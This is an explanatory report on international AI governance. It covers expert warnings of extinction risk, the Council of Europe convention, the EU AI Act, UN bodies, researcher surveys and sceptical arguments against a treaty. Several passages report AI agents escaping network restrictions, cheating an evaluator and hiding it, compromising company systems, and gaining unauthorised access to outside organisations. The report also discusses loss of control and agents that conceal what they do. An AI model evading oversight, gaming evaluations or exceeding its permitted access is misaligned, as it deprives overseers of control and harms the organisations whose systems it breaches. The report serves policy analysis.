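# Why there is no binding international regulation of advanced AI despite expert warnings of existential risk

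## What have experts warned of, and what would count as international regulation?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, some of the best-known AI scientists and the heads of several companies that build these models have publicly warned that the technology could lead to human extinction. As of December 2026, no treaty requires the United States or China, where the leading developers are based, to limit how those developers build or release such models.

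An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People usually have one of two routes to such an outcome from AI in mind, the first of which is loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines this as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by programming its goals directly, and it can learn to raise its score in ways they never wanted. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that leaves room for it. People can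 switch off a weak system and repair the damage once they notice a problem, but the existential concern is about a system so capable that they no longer can.

The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The fear is that a capable model could let a small group do what once took a state weapons programme. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 open letter, list examples of systems that governments might ban, including those that help people develop weapons of mass destruction and those that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Most such attacks would fall far short of causing extinction, though an engineered pandemic is often given as an example of one that might not. Experts disagree sharply about how likely either route is.

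### The warnings

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", as with other large-scale dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, signed it. The chief executives of three leading developers also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta signed.

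The sentence uses the phrase "global priority" but contains no policy measure, no deadline and no mention of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that the danger called for the same level of effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war, but the signatories signed only the sentence.

The demands became more specific over the next two years. In March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and a third Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao, joined other scientists at a meeting in Beijing to call for "red lines", limits that no developer anywhere should cross. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to "reach an international agreement on red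 lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by its launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, as well as ten Nobel laureates. The organisers now count more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. The text covers a much wider range of risks than the 2023 statement, including mass unemployment, disinformation and engineered pandemics, but does not use the word "extinction".

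The signatories chose no particular red lines and left that work to scientists and diplomats. The organisers describe the treaty they want in answers to common questions, which they say may not reflect every signatory's view. It would have a clear list of prohibitions, methods for checking compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would write the prohibitions into their own law. The letter asks for a finished agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but in their answers the organisers hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations by then, or a joint statement by willing states to launch them.

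One month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, issued a blunter demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. It said the ban should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the count later passed 71,000. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed again, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's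 release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gave possible human extinction as one reason among several.

The signatories did not say who should impose this prohibition or by what legal means. A ban on superintelligence would presumably have to be international to work, but the institute's later demands were for national measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (September 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on "every country" to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous lines of development and bar any company that failed basic safety requirements from its market. These demands did not include a treaty. Team Human's undated public pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, does call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". However, popular online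 video creators lead that campaign, and its influence comes more from their audiences than from expertise.

The UN panel published its warning on 21 September 2026. The General Assembly had set up the panel a year earlier and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and whose findings need no UN approval. The warning concerned an incident at OpenAI that summer. According to the panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

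The widely quoted line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" came from the press release, and the panel's own position is more guarded. Its "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already offers a remedy, as a technical mystery.

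The panel made no recommendations. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it covers only non-military AI. The furthest it went was to suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of corporate governance. (Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council two days later and called for international cooperation.)

Of these four warnings, only the Global Call, from September 2025, explicitly asks governments for an international agreement, so governments have not been rejecting a treaty that the experts had demanded since 2023. The four warnings are also not fully independent. Bengio signed the first three and co-chairs the panel behind the fourth; Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed all three open statements; Ressa, who announced the Global Call, is the panel's other co-chair. Company heads are harder to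 find in the later statements. For the Global Call, the organisers' release named an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security, not the chief executives who had signed in 2023. This may be partly because a company can accept a sentence about priorities more easily than a request for enforceable limits.

### What makes a rule binding

A government can regulate AI on its own territory without other states' agreement. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case for international regulation, which is based partly on harm from AI crossing borders and partly on companies operating across them. A state with laxer rules might gain a competitive edge, and others might then loosen theirs to keep up.

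A binding international rule is a legal obligation that a state has accepted, usually by ratifying a treaty. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that create no legal obligation, though a state that ignores them may damage its reputation.

A treaty becomes binding in stages. Delegates negotiate and adopt a text, which governments then sign. By signing, a state signals that it means to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is not yet committed to the terms. It commits to them by ratifying the treaty, which means giving formal consent under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, though presidents also conclude executive agreements, which bind the country without that vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.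 The treaty comes into force once enough states have ratified it to meet the number set in its text, and it binds only those states that have ratified. The process can stall at any stage. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it has never come into force because its terms require both countries to ratify.

Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways binding rules on AI can arise. Lawyers and governments can reinterpret an existing rule to cover AI, as some propose doing with the laws of war for autonomous weapons. States can add provisions to an existing treaty, as they did for automated driving in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Or they can create a new framework, through a treaty or through practice that becomes customary law.

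Tallberg and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that it leaned heavily towards soft law and had no central institution. They did not dismiss soft law, since documents that began as guidance can gain real force in relations between states. They also cited research suggesting that companies sign up to non-binding guidelines while avoiding regulation.

A rule would therefore close the gap only if it covered frontier AI and bound both the United States and China. A treaty on self-driving cars or on one type of weapon would not count.

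The third condition is the most open to dispute. The organisers of the Global Call point out that coalitions of smaller states and campaigners produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, although the largest military powers refused to join. Such treaties can shift opinion and change how non-members behave. But the experts are warning about systems that a handful of companies build, and a rule that does not bind the states with authority over those companies leaves most of the danger uncovered. The European Union, the third power that Tallberg and colleagues single out, matters less to the test because it has already legislated for its own market. A rule could pass the test and still be badly drafted, premature or impossible to enforce.

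### Anarchy, and three families of explanation

International law differs from domestic law most in how it is enforced. A company that breaks a national law faces courts and police, but there is no equivalent above states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The term does not imply chaos, since states keep most of their agreements most of the time. But when one state cheats, the others have to detect it and respond by themselves. A government considering a limit on its own AI developers therefore has to ask what it could do if a rival ignored the same limit.

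Scholars disagree about what allows states to cooperate despite this. Tallberg and colleagues group the explanations by whether they give most weight to power, interests or ideas.

Theorists of power begin with the major states and their concern for relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rivals. In the strongest version of this view, international organisations merely reflect the balance of power among their members. These theorists would expect neither the United States nor China to accept a limit on AI that might leave the other ahead.

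Those who start from states' interests are more hopeful. They think states build institutions to share information, make promises credible and make bargaining easier, and that an institution's design depends on the problem it has to solve. They would expect binding rules on AI once both governments thought joint restraint would serve them better than going on alone and had some way to check on each other.

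The third family emphasizes norms, history and the people who campaign for new standards of conduct. Its members would attribute the gap to how governments understand AI, which many still see mainly as a source of wealth and strength rather than a threat to be prohibited.

Tallberg and colleagues treat the three approaches as starting points for narrower explanations, not as competing doctrines. They also want research on private companies and campaign groups, which are not central to any of the three. In 2023 most work on global AI governance was still descriptive, and no one had systematically tested how far the distribution of state interests explains the existing rules. Tallberg and colleagues suggest the answer may depend on how AI is used. In military AI, one side's gain looks like the other's loss, while civilian AI leaves more room for rules that benefit everyone. A frontier model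 is hard to classify as military or civilian because the same system can write business software and help find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

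## What international rules on AI already exist, and what do they leave out?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU has its own law on the most capable models, and the United Nations has had a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI since 2025. The main question is whether any of these limits what American and Chinese developers may do with frontier models.

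### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers every stage in the life of AI systems that could interfere with any of the three. It is a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide freedom in applying them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to a 2020 feasibility study. The committee behind it thought that detailed duties might be premature and could obstruct innovation, and that states would more readily accept a looser text.

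The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to protect human dignity, equality and privacy in the use of AI, and to give people whose rights an AI system violates a way to complain. Article 16, on risk, comes closest to the experts' concerns. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, parties must require developers to test systems before their first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban uses of AI, but only uses that it considers incompatible with any of these, so the decision stays with each government.

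The treaty does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier models. A lawyer could still argue that it covers them, since an AI disaster that killed many people would affect the right to life, and Article 16 ties a state's precautions to the severity and likelihood of harm. Stoyanova argues more generally that the treaty's abstract wording does not weaken its obligations. But a government could probably comply without setting any limit on frontier developers, and other parties would find it hard to prove a violation.

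Most frontier developers are private companies, and the treaty applies to them only indirectly. According to Stoyanova, the early drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and companies. The negotiators dropped this in July 2023, along with specific entitlements such as a right to human review. Under the final text, a party must apply the treaty to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. The official explanatory report allows voluntary measures to count, so a government might satisfy the treaty by citing its companies' promises.

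Campaigners blamed the United States, which took part in the negotiations, for weakening the safeguards. Stoyanova cautions that the Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions secret, so any one state's influence is hard to document.

Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the explanatory report, the clause applies regardless of what kind of entity carries out the activities. A private laboratory's work on a model for an intelligence agency could presumably be exempt.

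The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters because people could lose control of a model before anyone releases it. An incident like the one at Hugging Face might well trigger the exception, but training a more capable model would not obviously do so. Parties must still tell each other, "as appropriate", about significant risks that have come up in research.

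Enforcement relies mostly on governments reporting on themselves. Each party must describe its measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must also give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but cannot inspect a laboratory or penalise a government. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

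The Council of Europe's treaty on AI is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its own members has signed separately, so the three would currently have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if enough of them ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not come into force until 1 April 2027.

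The United States signed the treaty on the first day but has not ratified it. China cannot currently sign, because signature is open only to the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the text, and the Council does not list China among those states. Once the treaty is in force, the Council can invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees.

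### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, comes much closer to what the experts have asked for. It applies directly to companies across the EU's 27 member states and has a separate category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models, including harm to public health, public security or society as a whole. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

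Article 55 sets four main duties for the developers of these models. They must evaluate each model, partly by attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to examine every such model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first two closely match the routes to catastrophe that the scientists describe. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties.

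The Act does not specify a capability at which development must stop. Under the code, each company writes its own safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to proceed with a model that fails them. The regulator can challenge a company's judgement, but this still differs from a red line, which would be the same for every company.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests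 for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

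The incidents were OpenAI's at Hugging Face and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first round of requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

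It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this leaves the regulator with no power over testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which could support the opposite reading. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on the market but not during the tests in which these agents escaped.

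*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed as a result. It also summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, whose supporters include Stuart Russell. The groups urged the EU to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company has used.

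The Act covers providers outside the EU if they offer AI systems on the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An American or Chinese developer that sells a frontier model in Europe therefore has to comply. If the developer keeps the model for its own use in California or Hangzhou, or sells it only outside Europe, the EU has little power to regulate it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

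### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both of its AI bodies by a resolution in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence. It publishes a summary report every year and can add shorter briefs on particular topics, such as its September 2026 brief on loss of control. It may not prescribe policy, so it has no authority to propose or draft a treaty.

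The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due to take place in New York in 2027. Each meeting produces a summary written by its co-chairs, not a negotiated legal text. After the second meeting, the co-chairs are to look for "common understandings" among governments, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024.

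The General Assembly could not have given either body the power to make law, because it does not have that power itself. Under the UN Charter, it can decide the organisation's budget and internal affairs, but it can only make recommendations to states about their conduct. It can also start treaty negotiations, and governments have often used it for that. They could in principle use the Global Dialogue to prepare for negotiations on an AI treaty, though its mandate does not mention them.

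### The instruments compared

The other main instruments are not legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted general principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The G7 group of large advanced economies followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Under the code, companies should check whether their models have dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction or copying themselves. Governments have also issued declarations at AI summits since November 2023.

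| Instrument | Date | Parties | Binding? | Covers catastrophic risk? | United States and China bound? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | OECD members and some other states | No | Only through a general principle of safety | No. The US adheres, China does not | None; the OECD tracks national policies |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 members and the EU | No | Yes | No. The US endorsed it, China is not a member | Companies may report voluntarily to the OECD |
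| AI summit declarations | From November 2023 | Varies; 28 countries and the EU at the first | No | Yes, at the first summit | No. Both endorsed the first declaration | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Yes, once in force | Not explicitly | No. The US has signed but not ratified, China has not signed | National reports and a Conference of the Parties |
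| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Adopted June 2024, enforceable from August 2026 | 27 EU states | Yes, on companies in the EU market | Yes | No, but their companies are if they sell in the EU | Information requests, evaluations, market restrictions, fines |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | UN body with 40 expert members | No | Yes, as a subject of study | No | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025, first held July 2026 | Open to all UN members | No | As a possible topic | No | None |

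The only treaty in the table does not mention catastrophic risk, and the texts that both the United States and China have endorsed are not binding. The AI Act is the only instrument that explicitly covers this risk and carries penalties, but neither the United States nor China had a vote on it.

### Is a regime already forming?

"Absent" may be too strong a word for international rules on AI, which somewhat resemble what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. The parts are also beginning to fit together. The convention and the AI Act define an AI system in similar terms, and the EU uses its own law to carry out the convention. The convention's preamble expressly allows governments to add further instruments on specific issues, so a later protocol on frontier models is conceivable.

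The AI Act is the strongest support for this objection. It already gives OpenAI and Anthropic legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, and they have to answer questions that a foreign regulator is asking them. A developer that wants to sell the same model everywhere may also find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere, as lawyers have seen with other EU laws. If that happened with frontier AI, European law could make American models safer without any commitment from the US government.

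Older international law also applies to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which binds both the United States and China, bans biological weapons whether or not AI helped design them. States also have a customary duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, but they have not agreed on what this duty requires of a government whose companies train frontier models.

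AI companies already have legal obligations under the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not commit governments to each other to limit AI. When OpenAI answers a letter from EU regulators, China learns nothing about what the American government will allow next year. Nor does the United States learn what China will allow when a Chinese company answers one. The EU can also change the Act without other countries' consent. In 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. It left the rules for frontier models in place, but no foreign government could have forced it to do so. European officials do not treat the Act as a substitute for international rules. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU is renewing its push for a global pact, and Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the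 UN.

The United States and China have made no legally binding commitment to each other on frontier AI. To address the experts' main worries, such a commitment would have to apply while a company is still training and testing a model or using it in-house, and it could not exempt everything that a government labels national security. It would also need at least one limit that is the same for every developer, and a way for each country to check whether the other was complying. If a company found in its own tests that a new model could evade human control, and kept using it privately to speed up its research, no international rule on AI now in force would oblige the American or Chinese government to stop the company, or even to warn anyone abroad.

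## Do experts agree, and does uncertainty about the danger prevent agreement?

Governments seldom understand a new technology well enough to judge its dangers, so they turn to experts. If the experts disagree, governments are less likely to want a treaty on frontier AI, because each has an easy reason not to restrict an industry it values. But experts can also agree that a danger exists without knowing how close it is, and that uncertainty can stop governments from cooperating even when they all want a treaty.

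### How experts influence what states want

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts that governments turn to when they are uncertain. In the standard account (Haas, 1992), members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise, meaning roughly that they direct their professional work at the same problem to improve human welfare.

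Many theories of international relations assume that a government knows its own interests. Haas doubts this for technical problems. A minister who hears that chemicals may be thinning the ozone layer cannot work out the right response from the size of the country's army or economy. Experts explain the causes and effects, and the minister then forms a view of what the country needs. If the same network of experts advises several governments, those governments may come to want compatible things, which makes agreement easier even though the balance of power has not changed. Experts can make their influence last by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats.

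In the same issue, Adler (1992), *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community did much to create the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war between the superpowers to learn from, so they relied on the experts' theories and abstract models. This matters for AI because it suggests that experts can persuade governments to control a danger before a catastrophe has happened.

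Haas also says the mechanism fails when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, since politicians then tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Power limits the influence of even a united expert community. In one study in the journal issue, experts could agree only on questions well away from political conflict, whereas frontier AI is close to the centre of it.

AI experts met some of Haas's conditions early on. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) cited their recognised expertise, their access to political and corporate leaders, and their fairly coherent demand that companies and governments take the effects of AI seriously. It also reported doubts that they were coherent enough on military AI, where they had not secured a ban.

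For extinction risk, the hardest condition to meet is the second, shared beliefs about causes. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them tended to worry least. This may be partly because people who are already worried read more about safety, so teaching sceptics about it would not necessarily change their minds.

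The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence, and agreement on that is Haas's third condition. One camp gives weight to laboratory demonstrations, theoretical arguments and experts' probability estimates, while the other wants a record of real failures or a tested theory before it will accept any such estimate.

The official scientific bodies have mostly avoided a common policy enterprise. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel includes people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States. The report endorses no policy, and the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe one. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks the UN panel could give governments a shared body of evidence if it combines independence and expertise with political legitimacy.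 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argued that AI researchers had no genuine mechanism for reaching consensus on policy, and proposed that their largest conference provide one.

Experts do agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out points of agreement among researchers from around the world, but it covers research rather than policy. The closest thing to a shared policy is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not say that it should slow down now.

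### What surveys of AI researchers show

Open letters don't show what people who didn't sign them think, so surveys are a better guide to how common a view is. In the best-known survey, conducted in late 2023 and released in January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

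Advocates of a treaty have used this survey as evidence of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites the 38% of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure. Many of them may still have thought the risk too high, since no regulator would license a power station with a 5% chance of destroying the country. But the survey did not show that the field agreed the threat was large enough to justify a treaty.

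The answers also depend on how the question is worded, and people do not seem to have a stable probability in mind. The same researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the likelihood that optimists about the field are more willing to take part. In a 2023 test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asking for odds instead of a percentage lowered respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of about 750,000.

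For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from many countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe over the next five years. Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic precautions.

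"Catastrophe" here covered more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion. A bad hurricane can cost that much, so these percentages are not odds of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their study is still relevant to a treaty because it asked who should act. The experts gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and thought that users and the general public were the most exposed.

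Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that, by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Of these results, this comes closest to a majority for restraint. But someone can favour a slowdown and still prefer national laws to a treaty, or think that no workable treaty is available.

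### The case that a treaty is unwarranted or premature

Some experts see no good reason for a treaty, so to them its absence needs no special explanation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent scientist in this group. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses him to illustrate a scenario in which the probability of an AI catastrophe is below 0.01% because people will not build unfriendly AI.

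Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the fullest version of the sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but deny that it will act like a separate species with plans of its own. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise around it, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this delay gives people time to notice what goes wrong and correct it.

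Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that safety depends on giving a model the right goals. Engineers already control dangerous systems they do not fully trust by limiting what those systems can access, monitoring them and building in ways to stop them. In the usual catastrophe scenario, someone gives an AI system enormous power before it has proved reliable in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies would have strong commercial and legal reasons not to do that. They call the risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the world works in a way that would make such a catastrophe possible.

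In an earlier essay they argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known physics. People forecasting extinction from AI have no similar record or theory, so they rely on personal judgement. A government that restricted people's freedom on that basis would, they said, be imposing one group's contested beliefs on everyone else. The argument has some force, because the survey answers vary so much with the wording of the questions.

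This leads them to prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Under nonproliferation, governments try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to require intrusive surveillance, concentrate power, and leave society more fragile if one of the few trusted developers fails. Resilience means strengthening defences that help no matter who has the technology, such as software security and controls on dangerous biological materials. It also includes gathering more evidence, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents.

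Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also worry about acting too early. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand them, it has become hard to change. A treaty makes early mistakes harder to correct because changing it usually requires the consent of many states. Had governments agreed in 2023 to limit the computing power used in training, the limit would not have covered much of the later progress, which came from letting models compute for longer when answering.

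A treaty might also protect the companies that are already ahead, because they can afford large compliance departments and a limit on new models could preserve their lead. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several company heads began calling for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that some experts doubted the idea and that China had called it a "Cold War tactic". Competitors who are behind are likely to distrust a leader's call for restraint, even if it is sincere.

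Governments could answer some of these objections through good drafting. They could put technical limits in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty, exempt smaller developers, and begin with the incident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor already want. The harder dispute is whether mistakes will be reversible. Waiting for better evidence is sensible if people can repair the damage after a failure, and a premature treaty could then do more harm than good. But if the first serious failure could cause irreparable damage, the evidence that sceptics ask for would come too late to use.

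The events of 2026 most weakened the sceptical argument that AI is progressing too slowly to be dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026. Anyone who relied on slow progress to dismiss the danger now needs a different argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's case already rested mainly on slow adoption and ordinary means of control.

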